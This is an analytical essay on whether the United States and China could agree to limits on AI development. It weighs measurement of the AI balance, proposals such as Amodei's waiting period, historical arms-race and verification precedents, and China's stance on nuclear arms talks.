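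In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) writes that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but are not especially worried about it, also expect it to change the physical world slowly. This suggests that the dispute is about the speed of change. Abiri's evidence concerns how many months a follower needs to catch up, whereas his opponents are making a claim about how much will happen in each month, so both could be right. If copying always takes four months and the leader gains 14 points a year, the copier is about 5 points behind. If the leader's pace rises tenfold, the copier is about 47 points behind. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is evidence of acceleration, but it is far short of tenfold.

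### Amodei's waiting period

A proposal to slow American AI gives a practical test of how much a lead of months is worth. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. In November he proposed to gain time by making any company that built a much more capable model wait before using it to help improve later ones. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

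Raschka found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days, which is close to the longer wait. If American progress stopped completely for 90 days with each new model, the first pause would use up almost all of that lead and the second would put the United States behind.

The wait would delay research by less than that because research would continue with the previous model. At 14 points a year, a 90-day-old model is about 3.5 points weaker than the newest one. At twice the pace it is about 7 points weaker, so the rule slows research more when progress is faster. Amodei calls the rule a "control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that restrains the reaction.

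The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect the day after he published the proposal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's separate six-week delay in training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research goes on. In Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the same group estimates that a 15 per cent cap on the compute used for improving AI would gain about a year.

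The last two columns below show the American lead each measure would leave if China did not slow down at all. A minus sign means the United States would be behind.

| Measure | Delay to | Estimated delay | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | −0.5 to −2 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
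| 15% cap on compute | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 12 months | −9 months | −5 months |

The estimates for the wait are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research at each stage also delays later stages. The paper's agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because both results come from one model.

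China would probably slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have weaker ones to distil and less worth stealing. If China only imitated American models, it would stay as many months behind as before, but if it needed no American help, it would catch up by the full length of the delay. How much of its lead the US would lose by waiting therefore depends on how much of China's progress relies on American models, which neither government knows. If an American company sells its new model during the wait, a Chinese developer with access through a reseller could also use the model for research while the company that built it could not.

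According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. Parrack (2026) argues more fully for the same conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He thinks the lead that matters is in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, slightly above the ratio in Epoch's October count. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. On those figures, the United States could give up some of its lead in models and win it back later.

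The AI Futures Project supports the waiting period but would make it longer. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause, but the year or two he hoped for in September is also longer than the seven-month lead, and he too wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing.

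### What parity would have to mean

If capability spreads too fast for leads to last, a tied score on a particular day matters little. A better test would be whether the trailing state can reliably stay within, say, a year of the leader. Chinese models have lagged by less than a year on average since 2023, although the gap has at times reached 14 months. By this test, China may already be level for practical purposes, provided it could keep up without American models and chips.

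According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to accept a lag of up to one or two years behind American models while it spends a decade catching up in chips, and to win by putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. A government with that plan would judge parity much more by what its AI was doing than by benchmark scores. But the account rests mostly on personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

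If AI-driven research can enlarge a short lead, parity requires similar research speeds, and so roughly similar compute, as well as equal scores. If the two countries' best models were level, but Chinese models gained 14 points a year and American ones gained 1.9 times as much (Parrack's figure), the gap would be back to 8 points in under eight months.

Compute might not be decisive either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots could eventually build factories and more robots, with output doubling in months. A state that reinvested more of its output, or ignored environmental rules, might then grow fastest. They worry that this would favour authoritarian countries. A Chinese leader who accepted their argument would have to weigh China's strength in industrial capacity against its lag in models and chips.

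On this view, timing would matter as much as the totals, because the balance that counts is the one on the day AI takes over most AI research, and nobody knows when that will be. States that were at parity a year earlier could no longer be level by then. If research were moving at ten times the old pace, a state one month behind would be missing what used to be ten months' worth of progress, and it might not find out until a year later.

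## Whether a missing threshold means endless deferral

A Chinese leader who wanted to be sure that China had drawn level in AI could not get that assurance from benchmarks, chip counts or anything American companies chose to disclose. If China means to wait until it is sure, it could be waiting for as long as the race lasts. The argument for endless deferral has three premises:

1. A trailing state refuses limits until it judges that it has drawn level.
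2. Nothing that it can observe in AI would justify that judgement.
3. Its leaders will not make the judgement without justification.

If all three premises are true, the trailing state never agrees. The third is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because a government willing to rely on a hunch could declare at any time that it had caught up.

The premises would imply endless deferral only if they held without exception, and none of them does. Each is partly true, since trailing states often hold out, the evidence about AI is poor, and leaders are cautious about treaties.

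### How sure is sure enough

There is some evidence about the AI balance, but it is uncertain. Whether that evidence could justify a judgement of parity depends on how sure the trailing state wants to be and how close to the leader it has to be.

Suppose it negotiates once it is 80 per cent sure that it is no more than one month behind. It estimates that it is *m* months ahead of its rival (a negative number means behind), and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* months. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of the probability lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. The state therefore negotiates when

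*m* ≥ 0.84*s* − 1.

Suppose the standard deviation is four months, so that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within four months of the truth. This figure is invented but reasonable, since published estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag alone have ranged from two to eight months. The state must then appear about 2.4 months ahead to be sure enough that it isn't more than one month behind.

By then its rival appears to be behind. If the rival uses the same rule and accepts the same estimate, it must also appear 2.4 months ahead before it will agree. They can't both appear ahead at once, so both wait. Both can agree at a measured tie only if 0.84*s* is no more than 1, which means a standard deviation of less than about 1.2 months. Even with a standard deviation of one month, both would be willing to agree only while the measured gap was no more than about five days.

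If the two states make separate estimates, each could believe that it is ahead. Suppose they are level and their errors are independent, with the same four-month standard deviation. Each has a 28 per cent chance of estimating that it is at least 2.4 months ahead, so both would do so about 8 per cent of the time. They could then sign a treaty because each wrongly believed it was ahead.

Military estimates often overstate a rival's strength. The political scientist Samuel Huntington reports in *Arms Races* (1958) that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Two states that overestimate each other in this way would each think they were behind when they were level.

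More testing would help only to a limited extent, because averaging can't remove an error that every estimate shares. If errors were independent, averaging 12 estimates would reduce a standard deviation of four months to just under 1.2 months. But a strong unreleased American model would make all 12 wrong in the same direction.

The deadlock also depends on a very strict rule. Here is where the trailing state must appear to be under some alternatives, with the standard deviation still at four months:

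| Confidence required | At most 1 month behind | At most 6 months behind | At most 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | level | 5.0 months behind | 11.0 months behind |
| 80% | 2.4 months ahead | 2.6 months behind | 8.6 months behind |
| 95% | 5.6 months ahead | 0.6 months ahead | 5.4 months behind |

At its average lag of seven months, China would already be willing to negotiate under two of these nine rules. Poor measurement causes endless deferral only if the trailing state insists on being almost level and very sure of it. Soviet leaders could have used a strict rule for launchers, since they knew their own total and the American total had stopped changing. A Chinese government that applied the same rule to AI would be choosing a standard it could not expect to meet.

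### Races that keep restarting

Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon, in which a state that falls well behind is unlikely to recover, and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. He described a fast qualitative race as "always beginning, never ending".

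For example, between 1858 and 1866 France drew level with Britain in steam-powered ships of the line, then took the lead in ironclads, but fell behind in both. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. By 1861 Britain was ahead again, with 53 to 35. But France had already turned to ironclads, and that May it had 15 built or under construction, compared with Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain led in ironclads too, by 19 to 13.

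Huntington concluded that qualitative arms races tend towards equality, because each new weapon reduces the value of the leader's existing stock and rival scientists often solve the same problem at about the same time. By his account, the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. If AI follows this pattern, China should repeatedly draw level or nearly level with the United States, as it did on Arena in February 2025. Endless deferral would then be less plausible, because China would have repeated chances to negotiate from rough equality, although each might pass before the two governments had agreed an agenda.

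Huntington also thought that a quantitative race was more likely to come to a definite end, whether through war, an arms agreement or victory for one side. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors classified the endings of the 12 completed races on his list. Five ended in war, four petered out and three ended in arms control. The three that ended in arms control were all naval races, and ships are easy to count. Twelve cases are too few to prove much, especially since the editors' labels are partly judgements, but the list supports the idea that arms control is easier when weapons can be counted.

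It also shows that a race can end without the trailing state signing an agreement. France gave up seriously challenging British naval superiority in the 1860s, and the two navies returned to a ratio of about three to two. After 1912 even Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, accepted a British lead of 16 to 10 in capital ships. Only France had ever drawn level, and both states were behind when they gave up. They accepted inferiority because overcoming it would have required more than they were willing to spend.

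The AI race is partly qualitative and partly quantitative. Developers replace their models every few months, which makes the race in models qualitative, but they also accumulate chips, and the United States leads in chips by about seven to one. Huntington would probably have expected frequent near-ties in models and a lasting American advantage in chips.

### Better terms later

A trailing state usually wants good terms, and waits for parity because it expects better terms then, whereas the first premise treats parity itself as the goal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces the problem of waiting for better terms to the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw a trade-off between the benefits both sides get from cooperating and each side's wish for the best possible deal. A state that holds out gives up the benefits of cooperation in the meantime.

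Suppose a trailing state is seven months behind and can either sign a freeze now or wait a year. If it waits, it has some probability *p* of drawing level, but otherwise it falls to 12 months behind. Its expected lag after waiting is 12(1 − *p*) months, and waiting improves on seven months only if

*p* > 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

If another year of racing does as much harm as one more month of lag, the chance of catching up must be over 50 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and a state that cared mainly about avoiding the worst case would sign even at better odds.)

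This state has to forecast whether its position will improve, but it never has to recognise parity. Forecasting may be harder than counting, but refusing to sign also relies on a forecast. A Chinese government would have reason to settle early if it expected tighter chip controls and better safeguards against distillation to widen the gap, and would wait if it expected to catch up, however well or badly it could measure today's gap.

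Settling early has its own problems, which political scientists have studied mainly as causes of war. In the 1990s James Fearon pointed out that war is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate to get better terms. An American official could tell Beijing how good the unreleased models were, but Beijing would have little reason to believe him.

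A second reason is that power shifts. Robert Powell's 1993 work, as Coe and Vaynman summarise it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), shows how the costs of arming and the resulting shifts in power can lead states to arm, or to fight to stop a rival from arming. A leader that is pulling away may promise generous terms today and demand new ones when it is stronger. The trailing state can foresee this, so a promise alone is worth little to it. A limit that stopped the leader from pulling away would be worth much more, because it would prevent the shift in power that made the promise unreliable. Both governments would have to be able to check that the leader was complying.

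Fear of a large shift could also lead to something worse than deferral. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that a state might start a crash programme or, in an extreme case, strike first if it expected its rival to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power for complete world domination. He doubts that AI could give the United States such an advantage soon, since even much larger gaps in power did not bring it victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. But a government that feared this outcome could still act on the possibility.

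Waiting costs money as well. Argentina and Chile expanded their navies in competition for about a decade while they argued over their border. Huntington recounts that in August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that his country could not bear the burden and must either use its armaments or reduce them. In 1902 the two countries agreed to limit their navies and send the boundary dispute to arbitration.

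Huntington thought costs had this effect only when they burdened both sides about equally. At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia, which was short of money, proposed a limit on military budgets, and a German delegate replied that his countrymen were getting richer every year. The United States might give China a similar answer about the cost of chips. If AI itself became dangerous to both countries, the danger would burden them more equally, and neither could escape it by being rich.

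### What inspectors would learn

The difficulty of checking compliance can prevent a treaty even when both sides know exactly how their capabilities compare. Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to catch it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned. The two sides can't reach a deal if one needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow.

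Their condition for deterring secret cheating, leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that monitors catch one that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the cheat's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the deal saves both sides, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance and then take away. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side the expected profit from cheating.

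When technology advances quickly, monitors need to catch a larger share of secret efforts. If *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, they need to catch one in three when each effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the next check. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, they need to catch about 88 per cent. AI developers can make a lot of progress between inspections, so AI probably calls for the more demanding kind of monitoring.

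In Coe and Vaynman's account, the naval treaties between the world wars worked because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, since civilian aircraft and factories could quickly switch to military use. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would show how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", and seeing it might have led France to doubt British promises of protection.

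A trailing state in AI could have the same worry. Chinese laboratories might not want American inspectors to see how many of their chips were smuggled, or how much they still relied on American models. The leading state would be wary of revealing how its models worked, as Anthropic was when it redacted much of METR's evidence. The access Beijing would need to best judge whether it had reached parity would also help it get there, so Washington has a strong reason to keep the balance uncertain.

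Still, it can be easier to check a limit than to measure the balance. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training runs above a certain size would need to know what large data centres were doing, but not which country had the better models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can reduce what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, and American designers found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

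Coe and Vaynman explain the timing of the first strategic arms agreement differently. A proposal to freeze missile forces failed in 1964, and they argue that the later talks succeeded because satellites had become good enough to check compliance. The Soviet Union was also much closer to parity by then, so both explanations predict the 1964 failure and the later success, and comparing the two attempts cannot show which factor mattered more. If better satellites were the main reason for the agreement, the Soviet case supports the first premise less than it seems to.

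One writer on AI verification for the defence website War on the Rocks accepts Coe and Vaynman's analysis of monitoring but doubts that the Cold War offers a wider precedent. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. A state that thinks winning the AI race could give it a lasting monopoly may see no reason for similar restraint. That would give either side a reason to refuse limits, even if it knew it had drawn level.

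### China's refusal of three-way nuclear limits

China has resisted nuclear limits for years, although warheads are far easier to count than AI capabilities. American officials want it to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing their arsenals. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420.

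China's explanation has hardly changed. In August 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to take part, because its capabilities were not at the American level (Euronews, 2025). In February, Ambassador Shen told the Conference on Disarmament that the states with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions" (Shen, 2026). In October, another spokesperson said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join "at this stage" (Meng, 2026), which leaves open the possibility that it might join later.

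This looks like the parity pattern, but with a threshold so distant that knowing where it is makes little difference. If China added 100 warheads a year (an illustrative figure), it would need 44 years to reach the present American total. American and Russian cuts, which China asks for, could bring that date forward. Huntington noticed that weaker states in arms talks appeal either to parity or to the need for everyone to reduce to a common low level.

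But China has never clearly said that it would sign at parity, and it may have other reasons for refusing. Shen said that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and that disarmament is "not a mere game of numbers". If that describes Chinese policy, China would not need to match the American total. The government's white paper of November 2025 does not settle the question, because it gives only a limited explanation of the continuing build-up, as the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes. A state with a small arsenal also risks more from inspections, which could help a rival to find and destroy its weapons.

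President Trump has described a much smaller Chinese request. In November he said that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their own build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That cut would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times the Chinese total. His is the only account, but if it is right, China might halt well short of parity.

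On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them. Xi's remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but one omission is weak evidence of a change of policy. The next day, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that the conditions for formal disarmament talks among the three countries were still absent. The United States is also an obstacle. It let its last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons expire earlier in the year and turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts.

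The nuclear case is evidence that a missing parity point doesn't explain every long refusal to accept arms limits. China can see roughly where nuclear parity lies and still won't negotiate. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did negotiate over troop levels, but more than fifteen years of talks produced no treaty. If China keeps refusing limits on AI until 2030, the difficulty of measuring AI will be only one possible cause.

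Beijing would, however, find it harder to argue that it is not in the same class as the United States in AI. State media have already announced that Chinese models are only about 3 per cent behind American ones. Chinese diplomats would have a stronger case if they cited compute, where the American lead is about seven to one, close to the eight-to-one lead in warheads.

### Deciding without proof

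The third premise, that leaders need justification before they act, fits history least well. Governments often make expensive decisions on bad intelligence. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building more than it had announced. In 1956 the US Congress gave the Air Force an additional $900 million after reports of Soviet aircraft production that later seemed greatly exaggerated.

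Both mistakes led to more weapons, as we might expect, because a leader who overestimates a rival wastes money, while one who underestimates it may lose a war or an election. A government that accepts weak evidence when it wants battleships may not accept it when someone proposes a treaty. So although leaders act without proof, they won't necessarily be as quick to accept limits.

The Soviet Union agreed to talks in 1968 on the mere prospect of parity. Huntington observed that politicians and agencies tend to believe the intelligence estimates that support policies they already favour. A Chinese leader who wanted an agreement could cite the 3 per cent figure or a benchmark that China had topped, while one who opposed it could cite chips or the models that American companies had not released. No accepted measure would contradict either of them, so the decision would depend more on their other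 motives, such as fear of accidents or hope of getting export controls lifted.

A treaty is harder to defend at home without an accepted measure, because opponents can always find one that shows their own side behind. Nixon had that problem even with launchers, because the 1972 totals were unequal, but the Senate still approved the agreement easily.

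## Whether the pattern applies without a threshold

If China cannot reliably tell whether it has drawn level in AI, one could draw any of three conclusions, each needing different evidence: the parity pattern is false for AI, it is true but useless for prediction, or it does not apply to AI at all.

The pattern would be false if China accepted a limit that kept it from catching up while its leaders still believed they were behind, or if it kept refusing limits after they believed they had caught up. China has not accepted a limit that would keep it behind, and outsiders cannot check the second condition without knowing what Chinese leaders privately believe.

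The pattern could be true and still not help anyone predict when an agreement would come. China's willingness to negotiate might follow its leaders' beliefs about the balance, but those beliefs might shift with every new set of benchmark scores. An analyst could then explain a treaty afterwards by pointing to a tied benchmark, or a refusal by pointing to a gap in chips, so no outcome would count against the pattern.

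If the pattern depends on a condition that AI lacks, it would not apply to AI, and what states do about AI would neither follow nor break it. If the Soviet Union negotiated because it could see that it was level with the United States, its behaviour is no guide to how a state will act when it cannot see whether it is level.

Which of these verdicts is right depends on why the Soviet Union became willing to negotiate. If the reason was equal launcher totals, AI lacks the essential condition, but if it was something else, the missing parity point may not matter much.

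### What changed Soviet minds

At the time, the popular explanation for Moscow's willingness to talk was that the two sides had equal numbers. Before the talks opened, Time reported that supporters of arms control in the American administration thought the Soviet Union wanted parity so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, believed that no significant gap remained and that this would make it easier to limit the arms race. His view fits the parity pattern well, but Soviet spokesmen had reason to claim equality whatever Moscow's motive for talking.

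Moscow may instead have wanted a secure retaliatory force, meaning enough missiles to devastate the United States even after an American attack. If so, it should have been ready to talk earlier than it was. In April 1968, CIA analysts asked why the Soviet ICBM force was still growing "when the credibility of the Soviet deterrent is more than adequately assured" (CIA 1968). They were also puzzled that Moscow had "dallied" over the American invitation to talks. Soviet generals may have wanted a bigger margin than analysts in Washington thought necessary, but the analysts' puzzlement suggests that a secure force was not enough to bring Moscow into talks.

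The third explanation is the cost of missile defence. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and needs 100 to reach their targets. If half would survive an attack and all of those would get through, it can deliver 200. If its rival builds a defence that stops 60 per cent of the survivors, only 80 arrive, and the state must build another 100 missiles to deliver the 100 it needs. It may also feel obliged to build its own defence. The State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (October 1968), an intelligence estimate, described a major Soviet effort on strategic defence since the war and forecast that competition for resources would intensify, even within the armed forces.

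The dates partly support this explanation. The United States announced a limited missile defence called Sentinel in September 1967. On 24 June 1968 the Senate rejected an attempt to delay its funding, and three days later Gromyko said publicly that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on both missiles and defences. But Moscow had apparently begun to move towards talks in May, before the vote. The CIA analysts also thought that accepting the American invitation early might have delayed the decision to deploy Sentinel, but Moscow did not do so.

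The agreements of 1972 are better evidence. The treaty on missile defence limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors at each and had no expiry date, whereas the freeze on offensive launchers lasted only five years. Soviet leaders were still worried about American defences in the 1980s, when President Reagan promoted his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to an American analysis in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, stopping SDI was one of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's two principal aims in arms control. The Soviet Union had been at parity for more than a decade by then, so this fear did not come from being behind in launchers.

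Soviet leaders also wanted recognition as equals. On 29 May 1972, three days after signing the arms accords, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles that based their countries' relations on "the principle of equality". This motive is hard to separate from the missile totals, since Washington was very unlikely to sign such a statement with a state that had only 200 missiles. A general improvement in relations is a less likely cause. In July 1969, four months before the talks opened, the State Department's *Current Soviet Attitudes Toward the US* repeated an earlier intelligence forecast of "chronic tensions".

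All four possible causes were present by the summer of 1968, so comparing dates does not distinguish between them. American analysts did not distinguish between them either. Their October estimate, in the State Department collection, listed the main Soviet aims as building a more formidable deterrent and overcoming the American lead. Equal numbers probably helped, but the evidence does not show that the Soviet Union would have refused to negotiate without them.

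### Four forecasts for China

Each explanation leads to a different forecast for AI.

| What moved Moscow | Nearest equivalent for China | When China would accept limits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | A tie in models or compute | When it could see that it was level |
| A secure retaliatory force | Being able to withstand or answer an attack by the best American AI | When it had enough, whatever the gap |
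| The cost of missile defence | An American AI advance that would be dangerous and expensive to match | When the advance was close, even if China was behind |
| Recognition as an equal | American treatment of China as an equal AI power | When Washington offered equal status |

Only the first forecast requires a parity point. The second depends on China's own needs, although American capabilities affect them. The fourth depends on American diplomacy, which Beijing can observe directly.

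The missile defence forecast nearly reverses the parity pattern, because in it the trailing state negotiates out of fear that the leader will soon move further ahead. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead relies on something similar. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could have had the same effect as Sentinel. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed the model's ability to find software flaws, and by mid-May the two governments were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing. But those discussions were mainly about keeping criminals and terrorists from using powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Both countries had that reason to talk, whatever China thought of the American lead.

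China's public support for AI rules doesn't seem to have followed the size of the gap either. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, well before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models look competitive. China issued another plan in July 2025, after R1, and Xi was still calling for safeguards in 2026. None of these proposals would have stopped China from catching up, but they suggest that a narrower gap was not what made China willing to discuss rules.

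Whether the pattern applies to AI therefore depends on how strictly one reads it. In the strict version, the trailing state waits until it can see that it is level, which does not apply to AI because China cannot see whether it is level. In a looser version, the state waits until it *believes* it is level. That could be true of China, but it predicts very little, because a government can find evidence at any time that it is level or that it is behind. It would be premature to call the pattern false while China has accepted no limit on how capable its models may become.

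### A trailing state that asks for limits

The direct challenge to the pattern comes from Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China has a "strong preference" for international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules, and because it knows that it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them. In their view, China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

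If they are right, China wants limits because it is behind, whereas under the parity pattern a state that is behind refuses them. But their evidence is thin. They rely mainly on the July 2025 plan and on China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they describe as familiar ideas about cooperation, technology sharing and governance. A government can favour these without wanting a binding limit on its own models.

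The argument about cheating also implies that a state expecting to cheat successfully should want a treaty whether it is behind, level or ahead, since only its rival would obey. China should then have welcomed limits on nuclear weapons, but it has refused them for years. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that cheating is easier in AI, where inspectors cannot see what a model is for. That is a fair point, but it would also give Washington a good reason not to sign.

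The parity pattern assumes that the trailing state would obey a freeze, because a freeze keeps that state behind only if it complies. If Chinese leaders expected to break an AI freeze undetected, they would have no reason to wait for parity before signing.

Their second reason does not require cheating, and a defender of the pattern can accept it. The pattern is about limits that would stop the trailing state from catching up. A different limit might hold back mainly the leader. Suppose the United States is at 158 points on some index and China is at 150, and both gain 14 points a year:

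| Limit | United States after a year | China after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 164 | 8 |
| Both freeze today | 158 | 150 | 8 |
| Common ceiling at 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

China has good reason to want the ceiling, even though it has not reached parity. With these numbers, it also has little reason to fear the freeze, because the gap stays at 8 points with or without it.

The Soviet Union favoured limits of this kind when it was furthest behind. Pilat writes in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy* that after the Second World War the Soviet Union tried to use arms control to limit the advantages that the United States drew from its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and requiring states to destroy their existing stocks within three months. The United States, which had the only atomic weapons, did not agree.

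This defence saves the pattern but makes it much less interesting. The pattern now predicts that a trailing state will refuse limits that hold it back and support limits that hold back its rival. Leading states behave in much the same way. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, he told the other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

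The remaining claim in the parity pattern is that rivals can accept equal limits once they are level, because the limits then burden both about equally. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, doubts even this in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He thinks China's AI industry is "approaching parity" but expects neither country to accept limits on the race to superintelligence. He argues that states can easily hide or falsify software and training data, that inspections would invite espionage, and that both governments worry about other states and private companies pursuing superintelligence. If he is right, even a perfect measure of parity would do little to help the two countries agree on limits.

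### What each side gains from the scores

American and Chinese accounts of the 2026 talks each attribute the other side's interest to their own country's strength in AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had called for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed especially to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

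The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so the partnerships announced in July cannot have caused the agreement, as the Chinese account implies. Bessent's account is harder to check. He may have meant that China would refuse to talk if it were leading, which is a claim about how the leading state behaves, or that America would refuse if it were trailing, which attributes to his own country the behaviour that the parity pattern predicts for China.

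Governments have reasons both to claim parity and to deny it:

| | Gains from stressing the gap | Gains from stressing near-parity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Credit for its policies, and a stronger hand in talks | Support for tighter chip controls, and an argument against slowing down |
| China | A reason to ask the leader to move first | Prestige, customers for its models, and a claim to equal terms |

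Officials can therefore change their emphasis without changing their views. In the November interview, Bessent called China many years behind in chips but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. Both statements could be true, but the first makes the American lead sound safe, while the second makes keeping it sound urgent.

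Chinese state media have the same flexibility. China Daily cited foreign sources (Bloomberg, Stanford and Artificial Analysis) to show that the gap was closing, which was sensible because readers abroad would distrust a Chinese score. But the same article included the specialists' list of what China still lacked, which would suit a government that wanted more time.

The press also has interests in the matter. In July the South China Morning Post reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The same article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". He was talking about American AI policy, but his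 doubts would apply equally to the balance between the two countries.

### Having enough

A state that sought sufficiency instead of parity would mainly have to measure its own position, which it can observe far better than its rival's.

Sufficiency is most plausible for civilian uses. A factory needs models that can run its machines, and it does not lose output because a better model exists in California. If Chinese leaders mainly wanted AI for industry, they could judge from their own factories whether a limit would leave them enough. But for firms that compete for the same customers, having the second-best product may not be enough.

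Cyber defence is a harder case, because how good a defender's AI must be depends on the attacker's. Suppose a country's important systems have 1,000 serious flaws. Its own models find 900, which its engineers patch. A rival's better model finds the same 900 and 50 more, so the rival can exploit those 50. If the rival's next model finds 990, the number rises to 90, even though the defender's AI hasn't become worse. Engineers can limit the damage by keeping backups and isolating important systems, but they cannot know how many flaws an unreleased American model would find.

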